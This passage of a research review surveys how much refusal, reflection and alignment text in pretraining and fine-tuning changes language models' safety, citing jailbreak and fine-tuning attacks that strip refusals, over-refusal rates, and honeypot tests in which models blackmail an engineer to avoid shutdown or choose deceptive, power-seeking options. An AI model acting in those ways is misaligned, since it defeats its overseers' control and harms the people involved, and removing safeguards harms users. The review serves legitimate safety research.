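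The wording of the refusals also matters. Kim and Kim kept their 256 harmful requests and changed only the answers. When each answer opened with a stock apology and then explained the problem, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 39 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal. It answered 71 percent after training on the explanations alone, and 80 percent when the explanations named the specific request. Compliance with harmful prompts rose slightly, from 2 percent to 4 or 5 percent. Apologies are identical across thousands of requests, so a model can learn to produce them in response to a worrying word, whereas an explanation has to fit the request.

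The choice of examples can matter even more than their number. Fine-tuning a finished assistant on ordinary tasks tends to weaken its refusals. To prevent this, *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the poisoning researchers) added 1 percent safety examples. When these were chosen at random, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still gave harmful answers to 59.2 percent of harmful prompts, averaged over seven tasks. The rate was 13.7 percent with the same number of examples, chosen because the model's own answers to them were furthest from a safe refusal.

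### Why the fine-tuning dose does not carry over

A few hundred refusals work in fine-tuning for reasons that mostly don't apply to pretraining. They come last, so little or no later training can weaken their effect. They make up a noticeable share of a small dataset, rather than being spread among trillions of tokens of other text. The model is trained only on the assistant's answers, in the same format that users will see.

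Format alone can strongly affect a small model's behavior. Menezes and colleagues asked their model factual questions in the template from its fine-tuning and in three common chat templates it had not learned. With the unfamiliar templates, the average probability the model gave its own tokens fell from 0.66 to 0.35, and its answers went completely off topic. They tested only four questions, before the safety training, but a refusal learned in one template could easily fail to appear in another. Refusals in pretraining data are nearly always in a different format from the one the model later uses.

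The fine-tuned models may also have learned some of this behavior in pretraining. Lu and colleagues and Kim and Kim used recent base models, whose pretraining data probably included chatbot transcripts and perhaps instruction data. If those models already had a weak tendency to refuse, a few hundred fine-tuning examples only had to strengthen it. Those examples would then be what is needed in addition to an unknown amount of similar data in pretraining.

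The fine-tuning figures give pretraining estimates that are too far apart to use, depending on whether the number of refusals or their share of the data is held constant. In a 10-trillion-token corpus, 1,000 refusals of 500 tokens each come to about 500,000 tokens, while a 5 percent share is 500 billion, a million times as many. A compromise is to make refusals 5 percent of the dialogue, which comes to 500 million tokens if dialogue makes up 0.1 percent of the corpus. This seems the most sensible of the three, because refusals compete most directly with other dialogue, but no experiment here tested it.

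If 256 examples at the end of training can make a model refuse 98 percent of harmful prompts, a standard refusal test can detect almost no additional effect from pretraining data. In the *DataRx* experiments, fine-tuning on harmless, ordinary tasks undid much of an assistant's safety training. A developer considering refusal data for pretraining should therefore test whether it makes the finished model's refusals harder to remove.

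## How much refusal and safety commentary has been mixed into pretraining

Safety researchers have also added text to pretraining data so that the finished model will decline harmful requests or make better choices, and they used far more of it than the poisoning experiments did. One of the smaller additions, short comments in a tenth of the documents, came to 2.7 billion tokens, 27 times what Zhang and colleagues planted. Four studies tested the effect of such data after SFT, but none continued to DPO or reinforcement learning. None tried to find the smallest amount that works. The teams varied what the added text contained or when they began adding it, and the amount usually changed too.

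### Refusals made from harmful web pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5. Developers often delete the worst pages, but this team kept their subject matter in other forms:

- A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained what was sensitive or dangerous about their content. It used 12 styles, from podcasts to classroom lectures.
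- Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became refusal dialogues, in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The team replaced "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations.
- A model then turned the refusal dialogues into moral lessons, written as articles or educational web pages.
- In harmful text, the team inserted a warning tag at random positions, about 5 percent of the length of the text.

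The main text gives a token count only for the rewritten pages, more than 100 billion. According to the settings published with the finished model, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, it was trained on 600 billion tokens. If the model went through the rewritten pages once, they made up about 17 percent of that training. There is no matching figure for the refusal dialogues or the moral lessons, so a developer can't use the study to work out how many refusals to write.

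All models had 1.7 billion parameters. For SFT, the team used about 200,000 general conversations and two public safety datasets, with refusals making up roughly 10 percent of the mix. They measured the attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful requests the model complied with. The base models instead had to complete the beginnings of harmful texts. The untreated base model continued 44 percent of them harmfully, and the treated one 11 percent.

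After SFT, the rate was near zero for every model, including the untreated one. The team then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and tested it again. This is called benign fine-tuning, because the new data is harmless and has nothing to do with safety. It weakened the untreated model's refusals a great deal, and the models with more kinds of safety data held up better:

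| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | About 8% |

Removing all harmful text from the pretraining data made the model less safe than leaving the data unfiltered. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to dangerous subjects if its training data never includes them.

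The refusal dialogues lowered attack success by 8.5 percentage points, but this figure doesn't isolate their effect. The model trained on score-0 and rewritten pages had nothing from the most harmful pages, so adding the dialogues also added material from those pages. To separate the effect of the dialogue format from that of the new material, the team would have had to present the same pages in another form. No model had refusal dialogues as its only safety data, and their effect might have been larger or smaller without the rewritten pages.

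The effect of the moral lessons is even harder to assess because they are rewritten refusals. Their 5.1-point improvement could come from the moral reasoning or from repeating the same content in new words. The team describes this as the largest gain, though its own figures show a larger one from the refusal dialogues.

The last row also depends on SafeBeam, the decoding method the tags are designed for, which considers several continuations at once and drops those most likely to lead to a warning tag. Maini and colleagues' main result in the NeurIPS abstract, a drop in attack success from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, therefore reflects all of the methods combined, and a developer who copied only the refusal dialogues shouldn't expect it. Tagging seems to need pretraining. When the team introduced the tags only during SFT, attack success after the mathematics fine-tuning was about 30 percent.

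### Starting later also means adding less

Five of the same researchers then studied when to introduce safety data, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing the safety data at the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never. Until then, the models trained only on text that counted as safe. SFT used the same general and safety datasets as before.

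A later start also reduces the dose. If safety data makes up a constant share r of the text once it begins, the total is

safety tokens = r × (1 − s) × D

where D is the length of the run in tokens and s is the fraction of training before the start. Starting at 20 percent therefore gives 80 percent of the full dose, and starting at 60 percent gives 40 percent.

Under ordinary sampling, in which the model picks each token from its ten most likely options, the safest base models were those that started seeing safety data 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining. The model with no safety data was the least safe. So the model given the full amount of safety data was less safe than the one given 80 percent of it, and apparently less safe than the one given 40 percent. The pattern was similar after SFT.

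After fine-tuning on GSM8K, starting at about 20 percent gave the best result under ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues are less consistent about the second-best starting point. One summary favors starting at 0 or 20 percent, and another favors 20 to 60 percent. The attack success rates are plotted rather than listed, so it is hard to tell how much the choice matters.

With SafeBeam, the earliest start instead gave the safest model before SFT, after SFT and after the mathematics fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues suspect that SafeBeam needs a very reliable link between the tag and harmful text, which the model strengthens throughout training. The exception was a test that used an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. With SafeBeam, models that started at 20 or 60 percent resisted these strings best, while under ordinary sampling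 the starting point made no noticeable difference.

Under ordinary sampling, more safety data did not lead to more refusals of harmless requests. Models that began seeing safety data at 0 or 20 percent of the way through pretraining answered slightly more of these requests than the others. In the fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, adding refusals tended to increase over-refusal. The pretraining mix also included much calm discussion of sensitive subjects, which may have helped the models distinguish dangerous requests from those that only sounded alarming. With SafeBeam, starting safety data early raised over-refusal a little.

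Average scores on seven ability tests were 37.2, 36.7 and 35.6 percent for the models given safety data, ordered from earliest start to latest, and 36.1 percent for the model given none. The safety data evidently did not harm general ability. Most of the difference in averages comes from one trivia benchmark, on which scores fell from 12.7 to 6.0.

Each starting point in this experiment was tested with only one dose, so no analysis of the results can fully separate timing from amount. The three treated models all trained on the same kind of mix for the last 40 percent of the run, however, so the full-dose model is unlikely to have done worse because its safety data was further in the past. The results also contradict a simple rule that more safety data is always better, at least if the differences are larger than chance variation between pretraining runs.

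Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the amounts differ, but reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so timing must matter as well. The results could also mean that safety data has a best amount, beyond which more of it does harm whenever it is added. A run with a smaller share of safety data from the beginning would help decide between these explanations. If the full mix were 10 percent safety data, a made-up figure, a run that introduced it 60 percent of the way through training would include 24 billion tokens of safety data. Another run could spread the same 24 billion tokens over all of training, at a share of 4 percent. If the two models turned out equally safe, the amount would be what matters.

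For someone planning a training run, the most useful result is that adding the safety data only in the last 40 percent of training gave a base model at least as safe under ordinary sampling as adding it throughout, with less than half as much safety data. But the error bars reflect five rounds of sampling rather than repeated pretraining, so the ranking of the three models trained with safety data could be partly luck.

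### Half a percent of tokens in a tenth of the documents

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added comments to web pages without changing the pages' own text. A language model with a constitution, which is a written list of values, wrote each comment as a first-person response to the beginning of a document. A made-up example, for a forum post about selling stolen phones, is "I wouldn't help with this, because the buyer can't know who the phone belongs to." The real comments, called reflections, also cite articles of the constitution. Each one starts with the marker that later opens the assistant's turns in conversation.

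The team commented on 51.4 million documents, about 10 percent of all documents in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. Those documents contained some 55 billion tokens, or 11 percent of the corpus, but the reflections averaged 53 tokens each and totaled only 2.7 billion, or 0.55 percent. Half of the chosen text was harmful according to the classifier from Maini and colleagues, and the other half was a random sample of harmless documents, included so that the model wouldn't learn to comment only on harmful text.

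The classifier gave 2.0 percent of the documents in this corpus a score of 4 or 5, which allows a guess at the amount of refusal data in the earlier SafeLM study. If the same share of documents in SafeLM's 600-billion-token run scored that high, with about 1,000 tokens per document and one 300-token dialogue per harmful page, the refusals would come to 3.6 billion tokens, or 0.6 percent of the run. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. SafeLM's corpus leaned toward educational pages, which probably include less harmful content, but its developers combined two classifiers to catch more harmful pages.

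Minder and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion. SFT used 300,000 conversations, 10 percent of them about safety, with answers rewritten in the same voice as the reflections. At each scale, they compared five versions:

- no added text
- no training on the harmful documents
- reflections throughout pretraining
- the same reflections only in midtraining, which here means the final phase with a falling learning rate
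- reflections throughout pretraining and again in midtraining

This design controls for the amount of reflection data much better than the one with different starting points, because the third and fourth versions trained on exactly the same reflections, once each. For the midtraining version, the team reused the commented documents in midtraining but trained the model only on the reflections in them. The match isn't perfect, because this version processed the documents twice, the second time only as context.

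The team ran three sets of tests. The first used questions with four options, only one of which complied with the constitution. The second used dilemmas from outside the training data, some with a risky or deceptive option, such as hiding fabricated results in a drug trial. For both, the team compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, because small models often refuse or avoid choosing when they answer freely. The third used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

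The benefit of spreading the reflections through all of pretraining depended heavily on the test and the scale:

| Comparison | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas: throughout pretraining versus midtraining only | About 4 points better | 19 points better |
| Dilemmas: throughout pretraining versus no added text | About 2 points better | 18 points better |
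| Harder constitution questions: throughout pretraining versus midtraining only | About 7 points better | 14 points better |

In the larger model, adding the reflections only in midtraining did not improve results on the dilemmas. Against jailbreaks, it worked as well as spreading them throughout training, or slightly better. Whether 2.7 billion tokens of reflections are enough therefore depends on the purpose and on when they are added.

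The model that saw reflections in both pretraining and midtraining trained on twice as many reflection tokens as the model that saw them once, throughout pretraining. The two did about equally well on the constitution and dilemma tests, but the first resisted jailbreaks better. The extra tokens probably didn't cause that improvement, since adding reflections only in midtraining gave a similar one with half the tokens. For this team's value tests, one pass through the reflections may already be more than enough, though new reflections on other documents might still help.

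The reason the benefit grew with scale is less clear. The larger experiment used a bigger model and five times as much text, which would include five times as many reflections if their share was the same. Any of these could explain the larger benefit. A developer who tested the idea only at the smaller scale would have found almost no effect on the dilemmas and might have abandoned the idea. Minder and colleagues caution that all their results come from one configuration and one random seed.

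The team also tested other versions of the reflections with the smaller model, and the results show that token count alone is a poor guide to their effect. On the constitution questions, neutral summaries and third-person comments did hardly better than no added text. The same was true of reflections on harmful documents when the model didn't also learn to predict the documents themselves. Limiting the reflections to only harmful or only harmless documents lowered both constitution and jailbreak results. That may be because it removed about half of the commented text, but it also removed the contrast between the two kinds of document.

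In one test, what the model learned from reflections on web pages in pretraining persisted through SFT and carried over to its answers as an assistant. For each of five articles of the constitution, the team removed every SFT example that cited it. The model with reflections in pretraining still cited the missing articles, on average at 21 percent of the usual rate, while the untreated model never did. How much carried over depended on the SFT data, since the advantage on the dilemmas shrank when that data contained the original answers instead of the rewritten ones.

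The share of safety conversations in SFT mattered much less for these values. At every share tested, from zero to 60 percent, the models with reflections throughout pretraining did better on the constitution and the dilemmas. Resistance to jailbreaks improved sharply with the first safety conversations and only a little beyond 5 percent. This suggests that a small amount of SFT data teaches the model to refuse, while pretraining influences choices that SFT doesn't cover.

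The reflections didn't make the models refuse too much. The smaller models refused 13.6 to 17.2 percent of harmless requests, depending on the version. SafeLM refused 33.2 percent, although Maini and colleagues had found no increase in over-refusal on a different test. When the team replaced SafeLM's post-training with its own, the rate fell to 17.3 percent, but attacks succeeded more often. Most of SafeLM's over-refusal therefore seems to have come from SFT rather than from the refusal dialogues in pretraining.

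### A verdict after every hundred words

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, went further and commented on all of the text. They divided each document into short segments (up to 100 words, for example) and used a small classifier to label each one either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. The label follows the segment, and the document ends after an unsafe label, which teaches the model to stop. The finished model adds the same labels to its own answers, so it has a kind of built-in filter as well as a tendency to refuse.

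A hundred words are about 130 tokens, and a verdict with its opening and closing marks might take 3 to 8, so verdicts would make up 2 to 6 percent of the text. That is more than 700 million verdicts in 100 billion tokens, at least 14 times the number of reflections in the previous study. Each verdict contains much less information than a reflection, and nearly all of them must be "Safe", because the team used a web corpus already filtered for educational quality.

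For SFT, Li and colleagues, who presented the work at ICML 2026, used half of an English instruction mix that included safety data, again with verdicts in the answers. The most informative comparison is between a 1.7-billion-parameter model with verdicts in both pretraining and SFT and one with verdicts only in SFT:

| Judging whether answers are unsafe | Verdicts only in SFT | Verdicts in pretraining and SFT |
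|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers the model caught | 80.35% | 91.22% |
| "Unsafe" verdicts that were right | 97.75% | 94.89% |

With verdicts in pretraining, the model detected more unsafe answers but also raised a few more false alarms. It was also more robust to attacks that supply the first characters of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Verdicts in pretraining helped at every size, but their advantage over verdicts only in SFT shrank quickly for judging safety as the models grew. A very large model may therefore need much less of this data in pretraining. Li and colleagues suggest adding verdicts only to a later part of the corpus, which would cost less, but they didn't test this.

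The main text also doesn't compare different frequencies, such as a verdict every 50 words or every 500. The closest evidence is from Maini and colleagues, who inserted warning tags at 3, 5 and 10 percent of the positions in harmful text. Attack success was lowest at 5 percent. They tested only three values and didn't report how much the results differed, so the best frequency is very uncertain, but doubling it from 5 to 10 percent evidently didn't help.

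The team also gives a reason for commenting on harmless text. They trained small models on about 2.5 billion tokens describing what invented drugs did, including their side effects. They left out every text that started from a harmful effect and named a drug that causes it. The models could often work out such answers anyway. An attack that supplied the start of an answer succeeded 30.6 percent of the time, compared with 7.6 percent for models that also trained on verdicts. Removing the side effects as well made the attacks fail, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from about 73 to 54 percent. If real models combine harmless facts in the same way, a developer can't choose the amount of safety data just by measuring how much harmful text the corpus contains.

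### What stood in for a change of dose

None of the four studies measured a dose-response curve. Each has a comparison that comes close, but something other than the amount changed or there were too few amounts:

| Study | Model and training text | Safety text in pretraining | Comparison closest to a change of dose | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens for the released model | Over 100 billion tokens of rewritten pages, plus refusals, lessons and tags | Adding one kind of text at a time | Each kind covers different material |
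| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens | The same data | Full dose, 80 percent, 40 percent or none | The smaller doses start later |
| Minder and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 2.7 billion tokens (0.55 percent) | One pass through the reflections or two | The second pass comes at the end |
| Li and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Perhaps 2 to 6 percent | Verdicts in pretraining or none | Only two amounts |

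The smallest effective dose for refusals or reflections is therefore unknown. Reflections at 0.55 percent had a clear effect in the 3-billion-parameter model, but a tenth of that might have been enough. A team could test this fairly simply by keeping a random half, tenth and hundredth of the existing reflections, spread over the whole run, and leaving the other documents without comments. The main expense would be a separate pretraining run for each dose.

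### Attack tests near zero

Even with those runs, the usual safety tests might not be sensitive enough to rank the doses. In preliminary results that Minder's team posted for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the version with reflections throughout pretraining had an average attack success rate of 1.7 percent. The team described this as 63 percent lower than without reflections, which puts the untreated model at only about 4.6 percent. A reader objected that some of the differences were not statistically significant. The apparent advantage over midtraining came mostly from one test with persuasive requests, on which the untreated model's rate was already zero.

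The team first replied that some confidence intervals overlapped but the signal was still clear, especially in each model's worst result across the tests. The reader pointed out that this worst result came from the same persuasion test. The team then agreed that the tests were nearly saturated and said it was looking for better ones. The full paper uses eight jailbreak tests, including attacks that adapt to the model. On most of them, an attack counts as successful if any of five answers is harmful. The paper's case for early reflections rests on the constitution and the dilemmas, where the models are far from a perfect score.

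A standard approximation shows how serious the problem is. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, a test needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts per model. Telling 4.6 percent from 1.7 takes about 565 prompts. That is feasible, but it only shows that the reflections did something. Two doses that both work might give 2.0 and 1.7 percent, and telling those apart would take more than 30,000 prompts. The difference that refusal dialogues made after benign fine-tuning, from 33.6 to 25.1 percent, needs only about 450. The calculation covers variation between prompts and not between pretraining runs, so it is optimistic in every case.

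Fine-tuning the models before testing them can raise the rates above zero, but the results so far disagree. Maini and colleagues found that safety data in pretraining roughly halved attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics, even without the tags. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 60,000 chemistry examples, success on direct harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Reflections gave no clear protection, although the models trained on them still did better on the constitution and the dilemmas.

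The type of text may explain this, because refusal dialogues show an assistant turning down a request, while reflections are mostly comments on what someone else wrote. The amount could matter as well, since the earlier study used at least 37 times as many tokens of safety text if its rewritten pages count as safety text. Fine-tuning on sixty thousand chemistry examples may also change a model more than fine-tuning on a few thousand mathematics problems. Comparing equal amounts of the two kinds of pretraining text, with the same fine-tuning, would settle much of the question.

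Fine-tuning on harmful requests with harmful answers is a harsher test. When Li and colleagues tried it, the attack success rate on SafeLM rose above 75 percent, despite that model's large amount of safety data. The rate on their own model stayed at 7 percent, but this relied on two measures that only a company controlling the model can count on. They mixed about 30 examples from the original SFT data into the fine-tuning data, and they started each answer with the mark that opens a verdict. Without these measures, the rate was 79.5 percent after harmful fine-tuning and about 21 percent after harmless fine-tuning.

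When Minder and colleagues added 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry fine-tuning data, attack success returned to about 2 percent for every model, including the one with no safety text in pretraining. A company that does all the fine-tuning itself can protect refusals this way with little extra data, so billions of tokens of refusals in pretraining would need to provide some other benefit, such as better choices in situations that SFT doesn't cover. Developers who release a model's parameters for others to fine-tune can't protect refusals this way, so the disagreement over benign fine-tuning matters most for them.

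## How much text about well-behaved AI has been added, and what outlasted post-training

A few thousand safety examples in later fine-tuning can restore a model's refusals, so safety data in pretraining is most useful if it improves choices that fine-tuning doesn't cover. Tice and colleagues tested this with documents about AI systems making such choices. The documents made up about 1 percent of pretraining, and the model trained on them still made much better choices after SFT and DPO. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a similar experiment on a stronger model, where the benefit mostly disappeared on questions unlike those in the documents.

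### Documents in which an AI chooses well or badly

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. They then midtrained them on another 50 billion, including 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the models the test format. Other language models wrote about 15 million documents, such as research papers, news articles and film plots, in which an AI faces a dilemma. The AI takes the aligned option in half of them and the misaligned option in the rest. The documents also give the AI's reason for avoiding the alternative.

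One model trained on 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about good choices, and another on the same amount about bad choices. Two more models trained without synthetic documents, one on ordinary web text and the other on web text from which the team had removed most material about AI.

The team tested the models on its two-option scenarios. The documents covered some of these scenarios, with roughly 2 million tokens for each, but not the held-out ones. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

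| Pretraining data | Base model, covered scenarios | Base model, held-out scenarios | After SFT and DPO, covered | After SFT and DPO, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Documents about bad choices added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Documents about good choices added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |

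In the base model, documents about good choices cut misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent on scenarios the documents covered and from 40 to 6 percent on held-out ones. The model evidently learned something general, but the held-out scenarios, which came from an AI safety textbook, were still fairly close to the documents because they concerned similar risks, such as deception and power-seeking. The models hardly differed on a test of five broad personality traits, and the team concluded that the documents' effect on general personality may be narrow.

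Documents about bad choices raised the rate on covered scenarios only from 45 to 51 percent and had no effect on the held-out ones. The untreated model was already close to the 50 percent that random guessing would give. Such documents can still do harm, since the rate rose to 73.5 percent when the team added them only at the very end of base-model training.

### What SFT and DPO left

After identical SFT and DPO, the gap between the untreated model and the one trained on good choices shrank from 36 to 22 points on covered scenarios. The gap persisted when a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. With that prompt, the rates were 33.5 percent for the untreated model and 9.3 percent for the one trained on good choices.

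Post-training made the treated model slightly worse, from 9.2 to 13.2 percent. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the post-training safety examples, which were mostly about misuse such as toxic content or dangerous information, and the pretraining documents, which were about an AI deceiving people or seeking power. The mismatch weakens the evidence that the documents' effect persists, because post-training rarely addressed the behavior the documents covered. It also gave the untreated model little chance to catch up.

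More pretraining and post-training might have closed most of the gap. The team gave the same test to the finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant, which was trained on none of these documents, and it chose the misaligned option 15.2 percent of the time without a system prompt. A model of this size can therefore get close to 13.2 percent without 5.5 billion tokens of special documents. Olmo 3's developers used far more pretraining text and more post-training than the team did, and the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

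The model trained on bad choices also ended up better than the untreated one, at 26.9 versus 34.9 percent. The team suggests that early exposure to undesirable behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. Maini and colleagues similarly found that removing all harmful web pages made their model less safe.

The untreated model averaged 49 percent on seven ability benchmarks, and the models trained on good choices averaged 45 to 47 percent. When the documents were spread throughout training, accuracy fell from 85 to 74 percent on easy science questions and from 66 to 55 percent on a test of physical common sense, but stayed at 62 percent on instruction following. Some of this could be chance, because the team trained each model only once and the added documents also changed the order of the other data.

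In further tests, the benefit persisted after fine-tuning on harmless data. But the documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to behave badly in a much wider range of situations.

### The same 500 million tokens at different times

The team also varied when the models trained on the documents, which gives some evidence about how the amount matters. One model trained on 500 million tokens of the documents, spread through midtraining. Another finished midtraining without any, then trained for 1 billion more tokens, half from the same set of documents and half repeated from midtraining. The original treated model trained on 5 billion tokens of the documents during pretraining and 500 million during midtraining.

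| When the model trained on documents about good choices | Amount | Share of base-model training | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | 1% | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| During midtraining | 500 million tokens | 0.09% | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| After midtraining | 500 million tokens | 0.09% | 0.9% | 15.2% |

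These rates were measured after post-training, on the covered scenarios and without a system prompt. Adding 500 million tokens at the end produced about 90 percent of the improvement from spreading eleven times as much text throughout training. The remaining 2-point difference is about as large as the uncertainty from the wording of the test prompts alone. The ranking reversed in a second set of models, trained on web text without most of its AI material, where the rate was 11.9 percent with the documents at the end and 15.6 percent with them throughout.

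The comparison between the midtraining model and the throughout model is more useful for judging dose. Both trained on the same documents in midtraining, so the main difference is the 5 billion tokens added to the throughout model's pretraining. The throughout model chose the misaligned option slightly more often than the midtraining model before post-training, but 11 points less often afterward. The early documents seem to have made the aligned behavior last longer without making it stronger at first.

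The two smaller doses contained the same documents, but the rate was 24.2 percent after one and 15.2 percent after the other. The documents placed last were closer to post-training and also much more concentrated, making up half of the text instead of 1 percent. The experiment can't separate these effects. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which used documents about compassion, also raises the possibility that text learned last is more salient, but suggests that adding text only after pretraining could understate the effect of mixing it in throughout.

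Even less text might have been enough for the base model. Tice and colleagues tested their models after every 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining and found that the rates usually settled early. By the first test, a model had trained on only about 84 million tokens of synthetic documents in midtraining. The team didn't run SFT and DPO on any of these partly midtrained models, so the tests are little help in estimating how much text would have a lasting effect.

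Other kinds of text did much worse than the documents about specific dilemmas, at similar or larger amounts. The team tried 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, and 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character identified by a special token. The rewritten classics consisted of only 5,219 texts averaging about 169,000 tokens, much of it plot and scenery, while the dilemma documents averaged about 740 tokens. Token count is therefore a poor measure of how often a model encounters an AI making a relevant choice.

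Every model in Tice and colleagues' experiment had the same size and nearly the same amount of training text, so they leave open whether a larger run would need the same 500 million tokens or the same 0.09 percent, which would be 9 billion tokens in a run of 10 trillion.

### A stronger model with reasoning training

OpenAI started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good choices (roughly 340 million tokens) and a second copy on the same amount of text about bad choices. A third copy skipped this step. No other text was mixed in.

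All three copies then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training on purpose because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents. The finished models scored similarly on ability tests.

The researchers compared them on three kinds of test:

- On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models came out in the expected order, with good choices best and bad choices worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller again on the textbook questions. All three models chose well far more often than the earlier ones.
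- Seven chat tests covered things like deception, blackmail and following OpenAI's rules for its models. The copies trained on good and bad choices had similar scores on five of them. Good choices led to better results on blackmail, but bad choices led to better results on a benchmark of concern for human well-being.
- In agentic tests, where a model works on a task over several steps, the average scores of the three copies were not significantly different. The copy trained on good choices did best on some tests and worst on another.

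On the chat tests, models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as a model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI alignment may have mattered more than whether the AI in the text behaved well. If so, some of the benefit in such experiments comes from the topic, and comparing treated models only with an untreated one would not show this.

### From 14 million to 350 million tokens at Anthropic

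In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had more success with a similar amount of text. They trained Claude base models on synthetic documents, then fine-tuned them on a small set of ordinary conversations. Their main tests were honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Training on 14 million tokens of fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution significantly reduced misbehavior. A larger collection, with more than 300 million tokens of varied documents about the constitution and some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 to 25 percent. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, so the researchers hadn't found where more text stops helping. Another large set, which strongly emphasized positive stories, reduced the rate from 65 to 19 percent.

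This is one of the few measurements of how the effect of such documents changes with their amount. The smaller sets weren't random samples of the larger ones, so their content differed slightly as well, though the researchers expect this to matter little. Anthropic hasn't published the size of the pretraining corpus, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of it each set made up.

The kind of text made a large difference here too. Adding 30 million tokens of stories about psychologically healthy AI characters to the existing documents reduced blackmail and other misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations unrelated to blackmail. The stories narrated the character's reasoning and inner state, unlike the fiction that failed for Tice and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues also used much more capable models.

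The same researchers found an even larger difference between types of conversation in SFT, and improving the answers reduced misbehavior more than adding many more of them. About 30 million tokens of examples in which an assistant resisted temptation lowered misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. Better explanations of the assistant's values in the answers lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and 85 million tokens of these improved examples lowered it to about 1 percent. Conversations in which the assistant advised a user on an ethical dilemma achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens. The rate was 19 percent without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit the constitution.

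Using a smaller Claude model, Kutasov and colleagues also found that the effect of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning. All the models improved, but those trained on the documents stayed ahead. However, this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers.

### Why similar amounts had different effects

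OpenAI says one possible reason for its result is that the dose was too small. Its 340 million tokens were about two-thirds the size of Tice and colleagues' smaller doses, and probably a much smaller share of the training data. If the original model had trained on 10 trillion tokens, a hypothetical figure, the dose would equal about 0.003 percent of that.

The amount of text alone is not a convincing explanation, though. The documents did affect answers to similar questions, even after reinforcement learning, so the model had learned something from them. Anthropic's researchers used about the same number of tokens and cut blackmail by more than half. More text could still have helped OpenAI's model apply the behavior more widely, but that would not explain why Claude needed less.

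The content of the documents is a more likely explanation. OpenAI used stories and reports about fictional AIs, such as a data center monitor that has to decide whether to report a flaw. Many of Anthropic's documents were about Claude itself and discussed its values at length. A model may learn what an AI monitor would do without connecting this to its own behavior. Kutasov and colleagues saw a small version of this problem even with their documents, since the trained models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

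Reinforcement learning could also have replaced whatever the model had learned. On almost every chat test, all three of OpenAI's models became more aligned during reinforcement learning, and this improvement was larger than the differences between them. The documents could therefore make less difference. This would also explain why the models differed less than in Tice and colleagues' experiment, which stopped at DPO.

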